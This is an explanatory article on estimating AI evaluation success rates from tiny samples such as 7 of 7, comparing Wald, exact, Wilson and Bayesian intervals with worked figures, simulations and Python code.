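# Perfect scores on very small evaluation samples: how much a result such as 7 of 7 shows

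## What a perfect score on a few cases leaves unknown

Researchers usually evaluate an AI system by reporting the percentage of test cases it passes. This percentage loses little information when there are thousands of cases, but it can mislead when there are only a handful. A score of 100 percent is especially hard to interpret because the data contain no failures from which to estimate how often failures happen. Doctors faced the same problem well before language models existed. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) reminded surgeons that a complication they have never seen in their own patients may still be a real risk, and that the risk they can rule out depends on how many patients they have operated on.

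A method, such as a monitor that catches misbehaving agents or an agent that repairs software, might succeed on all seven episodes in a test. An episode is one complete attempt that ends in success or failure. The method's observed rate is its successes divided by its episodes, which is 7/7 or 100 percent. Anyone deciding whether to rely on the method cares about its true rate, $p$, which is the share of successes over an unlimited number of episodes of the same kind and can't be observed directly.

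*Estimating Instrument Performance* (Lu, 2020), a guide to testing detectors for the US standards agency NIST, treats the observed rate as an estimate of the true rate, $p$. The estimate is unbiased, so its average over many samples equals $p$, but a single sample can be far from $p$. The standard deviation for $n$ episodes is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, which is 15 percentage points when the true rate is 80 percent and $n$ is 7.

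Seven episodes also give only a coarse measure of a method's success rate. The observed rate can take only eight values, and the highest below 100 percent is 6/7, about 86 percent. A method with a true rate of 95 percent will therefore score either 100 percent or about 86 percent or lower. Because no rate can exceed 100 percent, 7 of 7 overstates the true rate unless the method never fails.

### The chance of seven successes in seven episodes

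To get from the observed rate to something about the true rate, one needs a model of how episodes produce results. The standard choice is the binomial model, which gives the probability of $k$ successes in $n$ episodes:

$$P(k) = \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}$$

It rests on three assumptions:

- Every episode has two possible outcomes. An evaluation that gives partial credit has to set a pass mark first.
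- The chance of success is the same $p$ in every episode.
- The episodes are independent, so that once $p$ is fixed, the result of one episode carries no information about the next.

*Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) describes these as common assumptions for benchmark questions. (The CLT is the central limit theorem, the basis of the textbook error bar.) A constant success rate seems implausible because real tasks differ in difficulty. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, gives an example on its page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and 3 hours, an agent built on GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest.

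The model still holds when tasks differ in difficulty if a researcher draws each episode's task at random from the whole pool. Each draw then has the same chance of success, $p$, which is the pool's average. With seven fixed tasks of unequal difficulty, the chance of succeeding on all seven is the product of their success rates, which is at most the seventh power of the average rate. The independence assumption is more likely to fail, because seven runs of one scenario can provide much less evidence than seven independent runs.

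For 7 of 7, the binomial formula reduces to $p^7$, because there is only one way to succeed every time and there are no failures to account for.

| True rate $p$ | Chance of 7 of 7 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8% |
| 60% | 2.8% |
| 70% | 8% |
| 80% | 21% |
| 90% | 48% |
| 95% | 70% |
| 99% | 93% |

A score of 7 of 7 is good evidence against a true success rate of 50 percent, but it does little to distinguish between high rates. A method that works half the time has a 1 in 128 chance of succeeding seven times in a row. For a method that works 80 percent of the time, the chance is about one in five, so a perfect score would not be surprising. A perfect score is 89 times as probable at a true rate of 95 percent as at 50 percent, but only 3.3 times as probable at 95 percent as at 80 percent.

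The gap between 80 and 95 percent matters in use, because a success rate of 80 percent means about 200 failures in a thousand episodes, compared with about 50 at 95 percent. If the true rate is 80 percent, a second team that repeats the experiment with seven new episodes has a 79 percent chance of seeing at least one failure.

The 21 percent in the table is the chance of scoring 7 of 7 if the true rate is 80 percent, not the chance that the rate is 80 percent given that score. The rate most compatible with 7 of 7 is $p = 1$, which makes the result certain, but the same is true of any perfect score, even 1 of 1. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016) warn in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power* that even when one hypothesis fits the data best, many others may fit them very well too.

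More episodes make it easier to distinguish between candidate true rates. Lu calculates that a system with a true rate of 95 percent would pass all 20 of 20 tests 36 percent of the time. At a true rate of 80 percent, the chance is 1.2 percent, so 20 of 20 is about 31 times as likely at 95 percent as at 80 percent. *Natural-Language to SysMLv2 Translation via Conformance-Driven Iterative Refinement* (2026) evaluates a system that turns plain-language descriptions into formal engineering models, and all 604 of its cases ended in output that met the standard. The observed rate is 100 percent, the same as for 7 of 7, but under the binomial model a system with a true rate of 99 percent would succeed in all 604 cases only about 0.2 percent of the time.

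### What 95 percent confidence means

Researchers usually summarise the rates compatible with their data as a confidence interval, most often at 95 percent. The percentage describes the procedure that produces the interval. As Greenland and colleagues explain, if people repeatedly calculate 95 percent intervals in valid applications, on average 95 percent of those intervals will contain the true value.

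Suppose many teams each run seven episodes of a method whose true success rate is 60 percent. Each team uses exact binomial probabilities to calculate a 95 percent lower bound, the smallest true rate still compatible with its data. The 2.8 percent of teams that see 7 of 7 get a lower bound of 65 percent, which is wrong because the true rate is below it. A team that sees 6 of 7 gets a bound of about 48 percent, and fewer successes give even lower bounds, so the other 97.2 percent of teams are right. If the true rate were 70 percent, no team would be wrong, because the highest possible bound is 65 percent.

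The 95 percent confidence level is a minimum here. *Confidence Intervals for Adaptive Trial Designs I* notes that for discrete outcomes, such as counts, a procedure may be unable to achieve exactly the stated level at every true value. Some definitions therefore require only that the procedure achieve at least that level.

The 95 percent is not the probability that the interval computed from one sample contains the true value. If a team scores 7 of 7 and the true rate is 60 percent, its interval is wrong, and no probability attaches to that. *The fallacy of placing confidence in confidence intervals* attributes this misreading of the 95 percent to confusing what is true before the data arrive, when the procedure has a fixed chance of success, with what is true afterwards, when the interval either contains the true value or does not. A range that does have a 95 percent probability of containing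 $p$ is called a credible interval, and it requires a prior, a statement of how plausible each value of $p$ was before the test.

Experienced researchers misread confidence intervals too. *Inferences of p-values, statistically significant results, and confidence intervals* (Lytsy, Johansson and colleagues, 2026) reviews 55 studies of how students, researchers and professionals interpret statistical results. In one study, 562 Dutch students and researchers read six false statements about a confidence interval. About 2 percent recognised all six as false, and experience made no meaningful difference. Other researchers have criticised the questionnaire's design, so the 2 percent figure may be too low, but studies with other questions also found frequent errors.

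Greenland and colleagues list two further misreadings of confidence intervals that bear on small evaluations. Values outside the interval are not refuted, because the interval depends on every assumption behind it as well as on the data. A 95 percent interval also does not predict where 95 percent of future results will fall. Even in an ideal case with two equally precise studies, they give the first study's interval an 83 percent chance of containing the second study's estimate.

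The lower bound that 7 of 7 supports also depends on whether the confidence statement is one-sided or two-sided. A two-sided 95 percent interval usually divides its 5 percent allowance for error equally between the two ends, while a one-sided lower bound puts all 5 percent at the bottom and sets no upper limit. If the true rate were 60 percent, the chance of 7 of 7 would be 2.8 percent, as the table shows. That is below 5 percent but above 2.5 percent, so the one-sided bound excludes a true rate of 60 percent and the two-sided interval does not.

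According to Lu, a one-sided 95 percent lower bound equals the lower limit of a two-sided 90 percent interval. For 17 successes in 20 tests, the exact two-sided 95 percent interval starts at 62.1 percent, while the one-sided bound is 65.6 percent. The one-sided bound for 7 of 7 is almost the same, so a perfect score on seven tests supports nearly the same minimum success rate as 17 of 20.

The one-sided form usually suits a perfect score, because the practical question is how bad the method could still be. Greenland and colleagues defend one-sided tests when the question itself is one-sided, as when a doctor asks whether a new drug is at least as good as the old one. They add that authors should note when and why they depart from the usual two-sided results.

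The word "coverage" can also confuse readers because it has two meanings. "Perfect coverage" for a monitor normally refers to case coverage, the share of cases that the method catches or handles. Statisticians also use the word for interval coverage, which is how often a procedure for building intervals captures the true rate over repeated samples. In the example with many teams, the method's true case coverage was 60 percent, but a lucky team would have observed and reported 100 percent. The procedure's interval coverage was 97.2 percent.

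### Why evaluations stay this small

Good test cases are expensive. Bowyer and colleagues give several examples, with counts from 2025. CUAD, a set of 510 contracts annotated by law students and reviewed by experienced attorneys, cost an estimated $2 million. FrontierMath, a benchmark built with more than 60 expert mathematicians, had around 300 problems. MLE Bench had 75 machine-learning competitions, and AIME, a mathematics contest for school students, had 15 problems. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a review of a training technique for language models, lists AIME as having 30 questions. Even with 30 questions, one changed answer moves the score by more than three percentage points.

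Evaluating agents also takes a lot of time and computation. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) has 46 long computer tasks, and the average run took 88.9 minutes and 9.8 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes. Running the full set once therefore takes about 68 hours of execution time and 450 million tokens for each model. A successor, *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench 2.0* (2026), automates part of the task writing because hand-made tasks are hard to scale, but it still has only 77 tasks. Terminal-Bench 2.0, which *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) analyses, has 89 tasks with five attempts at each. METR needs one to two weeks for an evaluation of roughly 1,000 runs, partly because people have to check suspicious successes by hand.

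A researcher who studies real incidents of misbehaviour may have seven cases because only seven are on record, whereas in a small test, rare failures hardly ever turn up at all. At a failure rate of 1 in 100, seven episodes contain no failure 93 percent of the time. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that when the true probability of harmful outputs is small, showing that it is above zero takes an exceedingly large number of samples.

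A benchmark with hundreds of problems can still have very few in some categories. The 300 FrontierMath problems fell into 23 categories, an average of 13 each, and some categories had fewer than three. Bowyer and colleagues argue that each sub-task needs its own analysis, because questions from different sub-tasks do not come from one common pool.

A few tasks can greatly change METR's main measure, the time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model should succeed half the time. According to METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the suite has about 230 tasks, none longer than 30 hours, in about 80 families. Leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model on this measure, from almost 12 hours to just over 7. The post attributes nearly all of that drop to RE-Bench, a benchmark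 that contributes five tasks to the suite. The newsletter Understanding AI reported a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours for the same model.

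## Calculating an interval when nothing failed

Most textbooks put an error bar on a success rate with the Wald interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the observed rate. The standard error depends on the true rate $p$, so the method has to substitute the observed rate, written $\hat p$:

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

At 7 of 7, $\hat p$ is 1, so $1-\hat p$ is 0, which makes the standard error 0. The interval runs from 100 percent to 100 percent. Taken literally, this interval means that seven successes have ruled out a true rate of 99.9 percent. One success in one episode would give the same interval.

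The formula does a little better if one of the seven episodes fails. The observed rate is then 86 percent, the standard error is 13 percentage points, and the interval runs from 60 to 112 percent. The upper end is impossible, but the lower end sensibly allows for a true rate of 60 percent. With no failures, the interval excludes every rate below 100 percent, because the formula estimates the spread of results from the sample itself and a sample without failures has no spread.

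Textbooks attach conditions to the Wald interval because it has trouble near 0 and 100 percent. *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion* (Brown, Cai and DasGupta, 2001) collects these conditions from 11 popular texts. A typical one requires at least 5 (or 10) successes and at least 5 (or 10) failures, which rules out 7 of 7 because it has no failures. Brown and colleagues criticize the conditions because several depend on the unknown true rate, and so can't be checked, and because the interval can perform poorly even when they hold.

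Medical statisticians give the same warning about complications that have not occurred. In *Detecting a single event*, a talk at the British Standards Institution, Bland says that the usual standard error cannot be used when there are no events. *Safety evaluation and confidence intervals* (1997), a paper in an emergency medicine journal, adds that clinical studies with no adverse events often report no interval. Both recommend exact binomial probabilities instead.

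### Software that returns 100 to 100 percent

The collapsed interval is easy to get by accident. The Python library statsmodels calculates intervals with the function *proportion_confint*, and according to its documentation, the default method is the normal approximation, or Wald interval. With the default settings, 7 successes in 7 trials give an interval of 100 to 100 percent.

Inspect, the evaluation framework of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), has the same problem with its general-purpose interval, but it also offers a Wilson interval that avoids it. According to UK AISI's *Scoring Metrics*, Inspect's scorers typically report accuracy and its standard error, which for 7 of 7 are 1 and 0. The general-purpose interval uses Student's t distribution, which allows for small samples by using a larger multiplier than 1.96. The multiplier for seven episodes is 2.45, but because the standard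 error is zero, the interval still has no width. *Scoring Metrics* recommends the separate Wilson function for scores that are either right or wrong, especially with small samples or rates near 0 or 1.

The bootstrap uses no formula for the standard error, but it also gives an interval of 100 to 100 percent when all seven results are successes. It draws a new sample of seven from the observed results, with replacement, so some results can appear more than once and others not at all. It repeats this thousands of times (10,000 in one evaluation tool that NVIDIA documents), calculates the success rate each time, and takes the middle 95 percent of those rates as the interval. If all the observed results are successes, every resample is seven successes too, so drawing more resamples doesn't widen the interval.

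With 6 of 7, about a third of the resamples leave out the failure, and the others include it once or more. The bootstrap interval runs from 57 to 100 percent. Resampling can only draw results that are already in the sample, so the method needs at least one failure to work.

Bowyer and colleagues found that both the Wald and bootstrap error bars shrank to zero width for some models on the 15 questions of AIME 2025 II. Some Wald intervals also shrank to zero width, and others extended beyond the possible range, on a 20-question benchmark in which agents spell out strings of letters with 26 tools, one for each letter.

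### The exact bound

A better method calculates, for each possible true success rate, the probability of a result at least as good as the one observed, and rules out the rates for which that probability is too low. C. J. Clopper and E. S. Pearson published an interval of this kind in 1934. The probability is generally a sum of several binomial terms, but no result is better than 7 of 7, so here it is just $p^7$, where $p$ is the true success rate.

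For a one-sided 95 percent lower bound, "too improbable" means a chance below 5 percent. The bound is therefore the rate at which seven straight successes have a chance of exactly 5 percent:

$$p^7 = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 0.05^{1/7} = 0.652$$

A method with a true success rate of 65.2 percent would score 7 of 7 in about one of every 20 evaluations. Any lower rate would make a perfect score rarer than that, so the bound excludes it. For $n$ successes in $n$ episodes and error allowance $\alpha$, the lower bound is $\alpha^{1/n}$.

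A two-sided 95 percent interval allows 2.5 percent for error at each end. For 7 of 7, the lower limit is the success rate $p$ at which $p^7 = 0.025$, which is 59.0 percent. The upper limit is 100 percent, because a method that never fails would also produce this result. The 2.5 percent allowed for the upper end is therefore unused, and GraphPad's *The meaning of “95% confidence” when the numerator is zero* points out that the "95 percent" interval gives 97.5 percent confidence in such a case. The statsmodels documentation describes the same behaviour for its version of the interval.

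The one-sided lower bound for 7 of 7 falls from 72.0 percent at 90 percent confidence to 51.8 percent at 99 percent confidence. At the 99 percent level, a reader can therefore conclude little more than that the method succeeds more often than it fails.

The equation is longer when the sample includes a failure. For 6 of 7, the results at least as good as the observed one are 6 of 7 and 7 of 7, so the one-sided bound solves $7p^6(1-p) + p^7 = 0.05$. A computer can solve this by trial and error or by using a percentage point of the beta distribution, while a pocket calculator with a root key is enough for a perfect score.

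Bland tabulates the two-sided limits for samples with no events, starting at ten cases. Ten cases without a complication are compatible with a complication rate as high as 31 percent, and 40 with a rate as high as 8.8 percent. Bland remarks that these figures may be higher than intuition suggests. The same calculation applies to perfect scores, since a failure rate of at most 31 percent is a success rate of at least 69 percent.

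The Clopper-Pearson interval is called "exact" because it uses exact binomial probabilities, but its coverage is usually above 95 percent. Brown and colleagues therefore call it "wastefully conservative" and recommend other intervals unless a user needs guaranteed coverage of at least 95 percent.

### The rule of three

Doctors often want this bound without a calculator, so they use a shortcut called the rule of three. Hanley and Lippman-Hand set it out in 1983 in *If nothing goes wrong, is everything all right?* (*Journal of the American Medical Association*). If none of $n$ patients has a complication, one can be 95 percent confident that its true rate is at most $3/n$. The corresponding lower bound for a success rate is $1 - 3/n$.

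Eypasch and colleagues wrote their reminder twelve years later, during a boom in endoscopic surgery, because some surgeons were still claiming zero deaths or even zero complications in their series of operations.

The rule comes from the exact bound in three steps:

1. Take logarithms of $p^n = 0.05$. This gives $n \ln p = -2.996$, so $p = e^{-2.996/n}$.
2. Round 2.996 to 3, which gives $p \approx e^{-3/n}$.
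3. When $x$ is small, $e^{-x}$ is close to $1 - x$. Putting $3/n$ in place of $x$ gives $p \approx 1 - 3/n$.

The rounding in step 2 barely affects the result. Step 3 is inaccurate for small samples because $3/n$ isn't small. At $n = 7$ it is 0.43, and the rule gives a lower bound of 57.1 percent, 8 points below the exact 65.2 percent. At $n = 3$ the bound is zero, and with one or two episodes it is negative. The rule always errs toward claiming too little, because $1 - x$ is never above $e^{-x}$.

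Eypasch and colleagues give the rule for samples larger than 30, far more than the seven episodes here. *The First Positive* (2022), which applies the rule to medical testing, says that above 30 it agrees with the exact calculation to the nearest percentage point.

The testing example also shows how much can depend on an event that nobody has seen. With no false positives in 13,000 tests, the rule gives an upper limit of 3 in 13,000 for the false-positive rate, and the exact figure is 2.9954 in 13,000. When few of the people tested have the condition, even a tiny false-positive rate can produce more false alarms than true detections. In this example, the 13,000 results are consistent both with a rate of zero, which would make every positive result correct, and with a rate at the upper limit, which would make only 1.7 percent of them correct.

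For small samples, stopping at step 2 gives a more accurate bound. In *A modified rule of three for the one-sided binomial confidence interval*, Turpin, Patin and colleagues (2023) recommend $e^{-3/n}$ and find it a better 95 percent lower bound than the standard rule for all samples below 1,054. At that size the two formulas differ by about four parts in a million. For 7 of 7, the modified rule gives 65.1 percent, against an exact value of 65.2. Their formula for 99 percent confidence, $e^{-4.6569/n}$, gives 51.4 percent, against an exact 51.8.

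The modified rule needs a calculator, though, and anyone with one can compute $0.05^{1/n}$ directly. The original rule is still the one to remember for a quick check on a large sample.

### The Wilson interval

E. B. Wilson proposed a different repair of the textbook interval in 1927. It keeps the normal approximation but calculates the standard error from each candidate true rate instead of from the observed rate. A candidate $p$ stays in the interval if the observed rate lies within $z$ of its standard errors:

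$$|\hat p - p| \le z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a two-sided 95 percent interval, $z$ is 1.96. If the true rate is 80 percent, the standard error for seven episodes is 15 points. The observed 100 percent is 20 points away, or 1.3 standard errors, so 80 percent is inside the interval. If the true rate is 60 percent, the standard error is 18.5 points and the observed rate is 2.2 standard errors away, so 60 percent is outside. The interval can't shrink to a single point, because every candidate rate between 0 and 100 percent has a standard error above zero.

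To find the limits for a perfect score, set $\hat p = 1$ and square both sides at the boundary:

$$(1-p)^2 = \frac{z^2\,p(1-p)}{n}$$

One solution is $p = 1$, which is the upper limit. Dividing both sides by $1-p$ gives the other one:

$$1-p = \frac{z^2 p}{n} \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = \frac{n}{n+z^2}$$

Since $z^2$ is 3.84, the lower limit for 7 of 7 is $7/10.84$, or 64.6 percent.

The Wilson and exact methods give different results, even though this Wilson figure is very close to the exact one-sided bound of 65.2 percent. The Wilson figure is the lower end of a two-sided interval, and its exact counterpart is 59.0 percent. A one-sided Wilson bound uses $z = 1.645$ and is 72.1 percent, about 7 points above the exact one-sided bound.

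The gap comes from the normal approximation, which treats a lopsided distribution as a symmetric bell curve. Under the Wilson method's approximation, a true rate of 64.6 percent gives a 2.5 percent chance of a result this good, but the real chance of 7 of 7 is 4.7 percent. At the one-sided bound of 72.1 percent, the approximation gives 5 percent and the real chance is 10 percent. For this result, the Wilson interval therefore excludes some rates that the exact interval includes. Bowyer and colleagues still prefer the Wilson interval because its coverage in their simulations was closer to the stated level on average.

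One of the two common variants has a continuity correction, which accounts for successes coming in whole numbers. SciPy, a Python library for scientific computing, offers this variant. For 7 of 7, it gives a two-sided lower limit of 56.1 percent, which is even more cautious than the exact method's 59.0 percent.

The other variant, the Agresti-Coull interval, applies the ordinary Wald formula around the centre of the Wilson interval rather than the observed rate. That centre is the rate one would get after adding about two imaginary successes and two imaginary failures to the data, which for 7 of 7 is 82 percent. The resulting limits are 59.6 and 105 percent, and software cuts the upper one to 100. Brown and colleagues like the interval for its simplicity, but for samples of 40 or fewer they recommend either the Wilson interval or an interval that starts from a prior.

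### Starting from a prior

A credible interval needs a prior, and the simplest choice is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100 percent as equally plausible. Bayes' rule then multiplies the prior by the probability of the data, $p^7$, and rescales the result so that the total probability is 1. The updated distribution, called the posterior, has the density

$$f(p) = 8p^7$$

This is the beta distribution Beta(8, 1). Beta distributions are convenient because updating one only requires counting successes and failures. A prior of Beta($a$, $b$) becomes Beta($a + k$, $b + n - k$) after $k$ successes in $n$ episodes. The uniform prior is Beta(1, 1), so seven successes and no failures turn it into Beta(8, 1).

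If we accept the uniform prior, the posterior probability that the true rate is below $x$ is $x^8$. This gives a 17 percent probability that the true rate is below 80 percent and a 57 percent probability that it is above 90 percent. The posterior mean is 8/9, or 88.9 percent.

The usual 95 percent credible interval is equal-tailed, meaning it cuts off 2.5 percent of the probability at each end. Its limits are $0.025^{1/8}$ and $0.975^{1/8}$, or 63.1 and 99.7 percent.

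This interval leaves out 100 percent, even though that is the observed rate and the one most compatible with the data. It does so because an equal-tailed interval always discards the top 2.5 percent of the probability, not because of the data. After a perfect score, that 2.5 percent lies right next to 100 percent, where the density is highest. If a method's true success rate were 99.9 percent, more than 99 percent of teams would score 7 of 7, and all of those with a perfect score would report an interval that misses the true rate.

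A one-sided credible interval avoids this by leaving out the whole 5 percent at the low end. It runs from $0.05^{1/8}$, or 68.8 percent, to 100 percent. Because the density keeps rising up to 100 percent, this is also the shortest interval that contains 95 percent of the probability.

Even so, the uniform prior can't support the claim that a method never fails. It spreads its probability over a continuous range, so any single value, including exactly 100 percent, has probability zero both before and after the test. Someone who thinks perfection is possible has to give it some probability in advance, and with seven episodes the answer depends mostly on that starting belief. If the remaining probability is spread uniformly, 7 of 7 raises a 50 percent belief that the method never fails to 89 percent, but raises a 1 percent belief to only 7.5 percent.

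For a result of 7 of 7, the exact one-sided lower limit is the 5 percent point of Beta(7, 1), while the Bayesian limit with a uniform prior is the 5 percent point of Beta(8, 1). The uniform prior in effect adds one success to a perfect record, which raises the limit by 3.6 percentage points at this sample size.

### Predicting the next episodes

In the 18th century, Pierre-Simon Laplace used the same reasoning to predict the next result in a series. With a uniform prior, the chance that the next episode succeeds after $k$ successes in $n$ is

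$$\frac{k+1}{n+2}$$

This is Laplace's rule of succession. After 7 of 7 it gives 8/9, the mean of the posterior. The estimate is below 100 percent because the prior allowed for failures and seven episodes are too few to rule them out.

The chance that the next seven episodes all succeed is more useful to someone who is thinking of repeating the test. Each new success would be further evidence of reliability, so the chance rises from one episode to the next:

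$$\frac{8}{9}\times\frac{9}{10}\times\frac{10}{11}\times\cdots\times\frac{14}{15} = \frac{8}{15}$$

Almost all the factors cancel, leaving 8/15, or 53 percent. A second run of seven episodes is thus only slightly more likely than not to repeat the perfect score. Raising 8/9 to the seventh power would give 44 percent, which is too low because the true rate is not known to be 8/9. The chance of no failures in the next 100 episodes is 8/108, or 7 percent.

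### How much the choice of prior matters

The best known of the other priors meant to be neutral is the Jeffreys prior, Beta(½, ½), which puts more weight near 0 and 100 percent than in the middle. It gives rates above 90 percent a starting probability of 20 percent, twice what the uniform prior gives them. Statisticians like it because its intervals tend to have good coverage. For small samples, Brown and colleagues recommend either the Jeffreys or the Wilson interval.

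After 7 of 7, the posterior is Beta(7.5, 0.5), with a mean of 93.8 percent. Its percentiles have no simple formula, but Brown and colleagues tabulate the interval limits for samples of 7 to 30. They give 0 to 29.2 percent for 0 of 7, so by symmetry the interval for 7 of 7 is 70.8 to 100 percent. The one-sided lower bound is 76.8 percent.

For 7 of 7, a strictly equal-tailed Jeffreys interval would have an upper limit of 99.99 percent. Brown and colleagues set the upper limit to 100 percent after a perfect score, because otherwise the interval's coverage falls to zero as the true rate approaches 100 percent. They also consider the lower limit too high after a perfect score, so their modified version of the interval replaces it with $(\alpha/2)^{1/n}$. For 7 of 7, this is the exact two-sided limit of 59.0 percent, so the modified Jeffreys interval is the same as the Clopper-Pearson interval.

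Two supposedly neutral priors, the uniform and the Jeffreys, give one-sided bounds of 69 and 77 percent from the same seven episodes. The chance of seven more successes in a row is 53 percent with the uniform prior and 71 percent with the Jeffreys prior. With hundreds of episodes the choice of prior would matter little, but here the difference between the two bounds is as large as the gap between the exact and Wilson bounds.

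*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* (2022) argues that such conflicts are a reason to give up on neutral priors and use informative ones, which include what people already know about the event. For example, if an earlier version of a method succeeded in 18 of 20 similar episodes, one might start from Beta(19, 3) instead of Beta(1, 1). Seven new successes would then give Beta(26, 3), with an average of 90 percent and a one-sided bound of 79 percent. Most of that confidence comes from the earlier 20 episodes, so it is justified only if they are comparable to the new ones.

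The paper also warns that deliberately cautious estimates can distort later calculations. If a team budgets for repairing the failures in 1,000 expected episodes, the exact one-sided bound would have it plan for 348 failures, compared with 111 from the mean of the uniform posterior and about 63 from the Jeffreys mean. The bound describes a bad case, so using it as a forecast overstates the expected repair cost. The paper says it is "better to be candid than conservative" and recommends carrying the whole posterior through the calculation.

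Bowyer and colleagues prefer broad uniform priors for benchmarks, so that the error bars reflect the results rather than anyone's expectations of a particular model. They accept that an informative prior can give tighter intervals, but say that the information it needs is usually unavailable or unreliable. Their preference seems right for a published score. Readers may not share the developer's expectations, and a developer who expects success could turn 7 of 7 into a much stronger claim by choosing a favourable prior. The case for using earlier evidence is stronger within a team that has to make a decision.

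### All the results for 7 of 7

The table gives each method's two-sided 95 percent interval and its one-sided 95 percent lower bound, in percent. The rule of three and its modified form give only one-sided bounds.

| Method | Two-sided interval | One-sided lower bound |
|---|---|---|
| Wald | 100 to 100 | 100 |
| Bootstrap | 100 to 100 | 100 |
| Clopper-Pearson (exact) | 59.0 to 100 | 65.2 |
| Rule of three, $1 - 3/n$ | – | 57.1 |
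| Modified rule, $e^{-3/n}$ | – | 65.1 |
| Wilson | 64.6 to 100 | 72.1 |
| Wilson with continuity correction | 56.1 to 100 | 62.8 |
| Agresti-Coull | 59.6 to 100 | 67.8 |
| Uniform prior | 63.1 to 99.7 | 68.8 |
| Jeffreys prior | 70.8 to 100 | 76.8 |

Every method except the Wald interval and the bootstrap allows a true rate below 80 percent, but the lower limits differ. One method's one-sided bound can also be close to another's two-sided limit, so a figure such as "at least 65 percent" means little unless the method is named and the bound is identified as one-sided or two-sided. The exact one-sided bound is the easiest to defend for a perfect score because it needs neither a prior nor a normal approximation.

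Sample size matters more than the choice among these methods. This table shows the exact one-sided 95 percent bound for perfect scores on samples of different sizes, with the rule of three for comparison.

| Perfect score | Exact lower bound | Rule of three |
|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 37% | 0% |
| 7 of 7 | 65% | 57% |
| 20 of 20 | 86% | 85% |
| 50 of 50 | 94% | 94% |
| 100 of 100 | 97% | 97% |
| 300 of 300 | 99% | 99% |

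A few lines of Python reproduce the main results. SciPy's *BinomTestResult.proportion_ci* uses the exact method by default, so the interval doesn't shrink to zero width at 7 of 7. The default interval is two-sided, and the user has to set `alternative="greater"` in the test itself to get a one-sided bound. That setting also changes the critical value in the Wilson method from 1.96 to 1.645.

```python
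from scipy.stats import binomtest, beta

k, n = 7, 7
two_sided = binomtest(k, n)
one_sided = binomtest(k, n, alternative="greater")

two_sided.proportion_ci(method="exact")     # 0.590 to 1
one_sided.proportion_ci(method="exact")     # 0.652 to 1
two_sided.proportion_ci(method="wilson")    # 0.646 to 1
one_sided.proportion_ci(method="wilson")    # 0.721 to 1

uniform = beta(k + 1, n - k + 1)
uniform.interval(0.95)                      # 0.631 to 0.997
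uniform.ppf(0.05)                           # 0.688, one-sided

jeffreys = beta(k + 0.5, n - k + 0.5)
jeffreys.ppf(0.025)                         # 0.708; set the upper limit to 1
jeffreys.ppf(0.05)                          # 0.768, one-sided
```

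## How well the intervals work on small evaluations

The usable methods give intervals for 7 of 7 that differ by several percentage points. The seven episodes can't settle the disagreement, because nobody knows the true rate behind them. Statisticians therefore compare the methods by simulation. They pick a true rate, have a computer generate many small evaluations from it, and build an interval from each one. The interval coverage is the share of these intervals that contain the true rate.

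### Simulated evaluations with known true rates

Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates at random, with every value from 0 to 100 percent equally likely. For each rate they generated 200 datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions), for 80,000 in total. They ran the experiment five times, and the results barely changed.

The Wald and bootstrap intervals fell well short of their stated confidence level. Even with 100 questions, the 95 percent Wald interval contained the true rate only 92.5 percent of the time, so it missed one and a half times as often as it should. The Wilson interval and the credible interval with a uniform prior stayed close to the stated level even on the smallest datasets.

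For a single success rate, one can also calculate average interval coverage directly, as Agresti and Coull (1998) did in *Approximate is Better than "Exact" for Interval Estimation of Binomial Proportions* for true rates spread evenly from 0 to 100 percent. For 100 episodes, they calculated an average coverage of 92.2 percent for the Wald interval, almost the same as the simulated figure.

| Episodes | Wald | Wilson | Clopper-Pearson |
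|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 64.1% | 95.5% | 99.0% |
| 15 | 81.9% | 95.3% | 98.0% |
| 30 | 87.5% | 95.2% | 97.3% |
| 50 | 90.1% | 95.2% | 96.9% |
| 100 | 92.2% | 95.1% | 96.5% |

Using the larger multiplier from Student's t distribution hardly helps. With five episodes it raises the Wald figure from 64.1 to 66.4 percent.

Agresti and Coull show that the Wilson interval is narrower than the Wald interval whenever the observed rate is between 15 and 85 percent. For 5 of 7, the Wald interval runs from 38 to 105 percent and the Wilson interval from 36 to 92 percent. The Wald interval's main fault is its position, not its width. It is centred on the observed rate, while the Wilson interval is shifted toward 50 percent, where the true rate has more room to differ from the observed one.

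The good result for the credible interval is less informative than it looks, because Bowyer and colleagues drew their true rates from a uniform distribution, which is also the interval's prior. When the two match, a 95 percent credible interval is mathematically guaranteed to have an average coverage of exactly 95 percent at every sample size. The paper's appendix has a better test, which draws the true rates from other distributions but keeps the uniform prior. In one version, nearly all the true rates lie between about 75 and 90 percent. The mismatch made the credible intervals too wide, which is safer than being too narrow, and the problem faded fairly quickly as the datasets grew.

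The same paper says a Wald interval runs past 100 percent when there is at least one failure and the share of failures is below $1/(1+n/z^2)$. This explains the odd error bars on the paper's two real benchmarks. On the 15 problems of AIME 2025 II, the interval passes 100 percent at 12, 13 and 14 correct answers and has no width at 15, so a model that gets 12 or more right can't get a sensible Wald interval. On the 20-question tool-use benchmark, the interval first passes 100 percent at 17 correct answers.

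Newer simulations in Arawjo (2026), *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, put more weight on very high and very low success rates. They cover 12 true rates from 2 to 98 percent, seven of which are at most 10 percent or at least 90 percent, with 2,000 repetitions for each combination of rate and sample size. Arawjo used them to choose the default methods for evalstats, a Python package for analysing AI evaluations.

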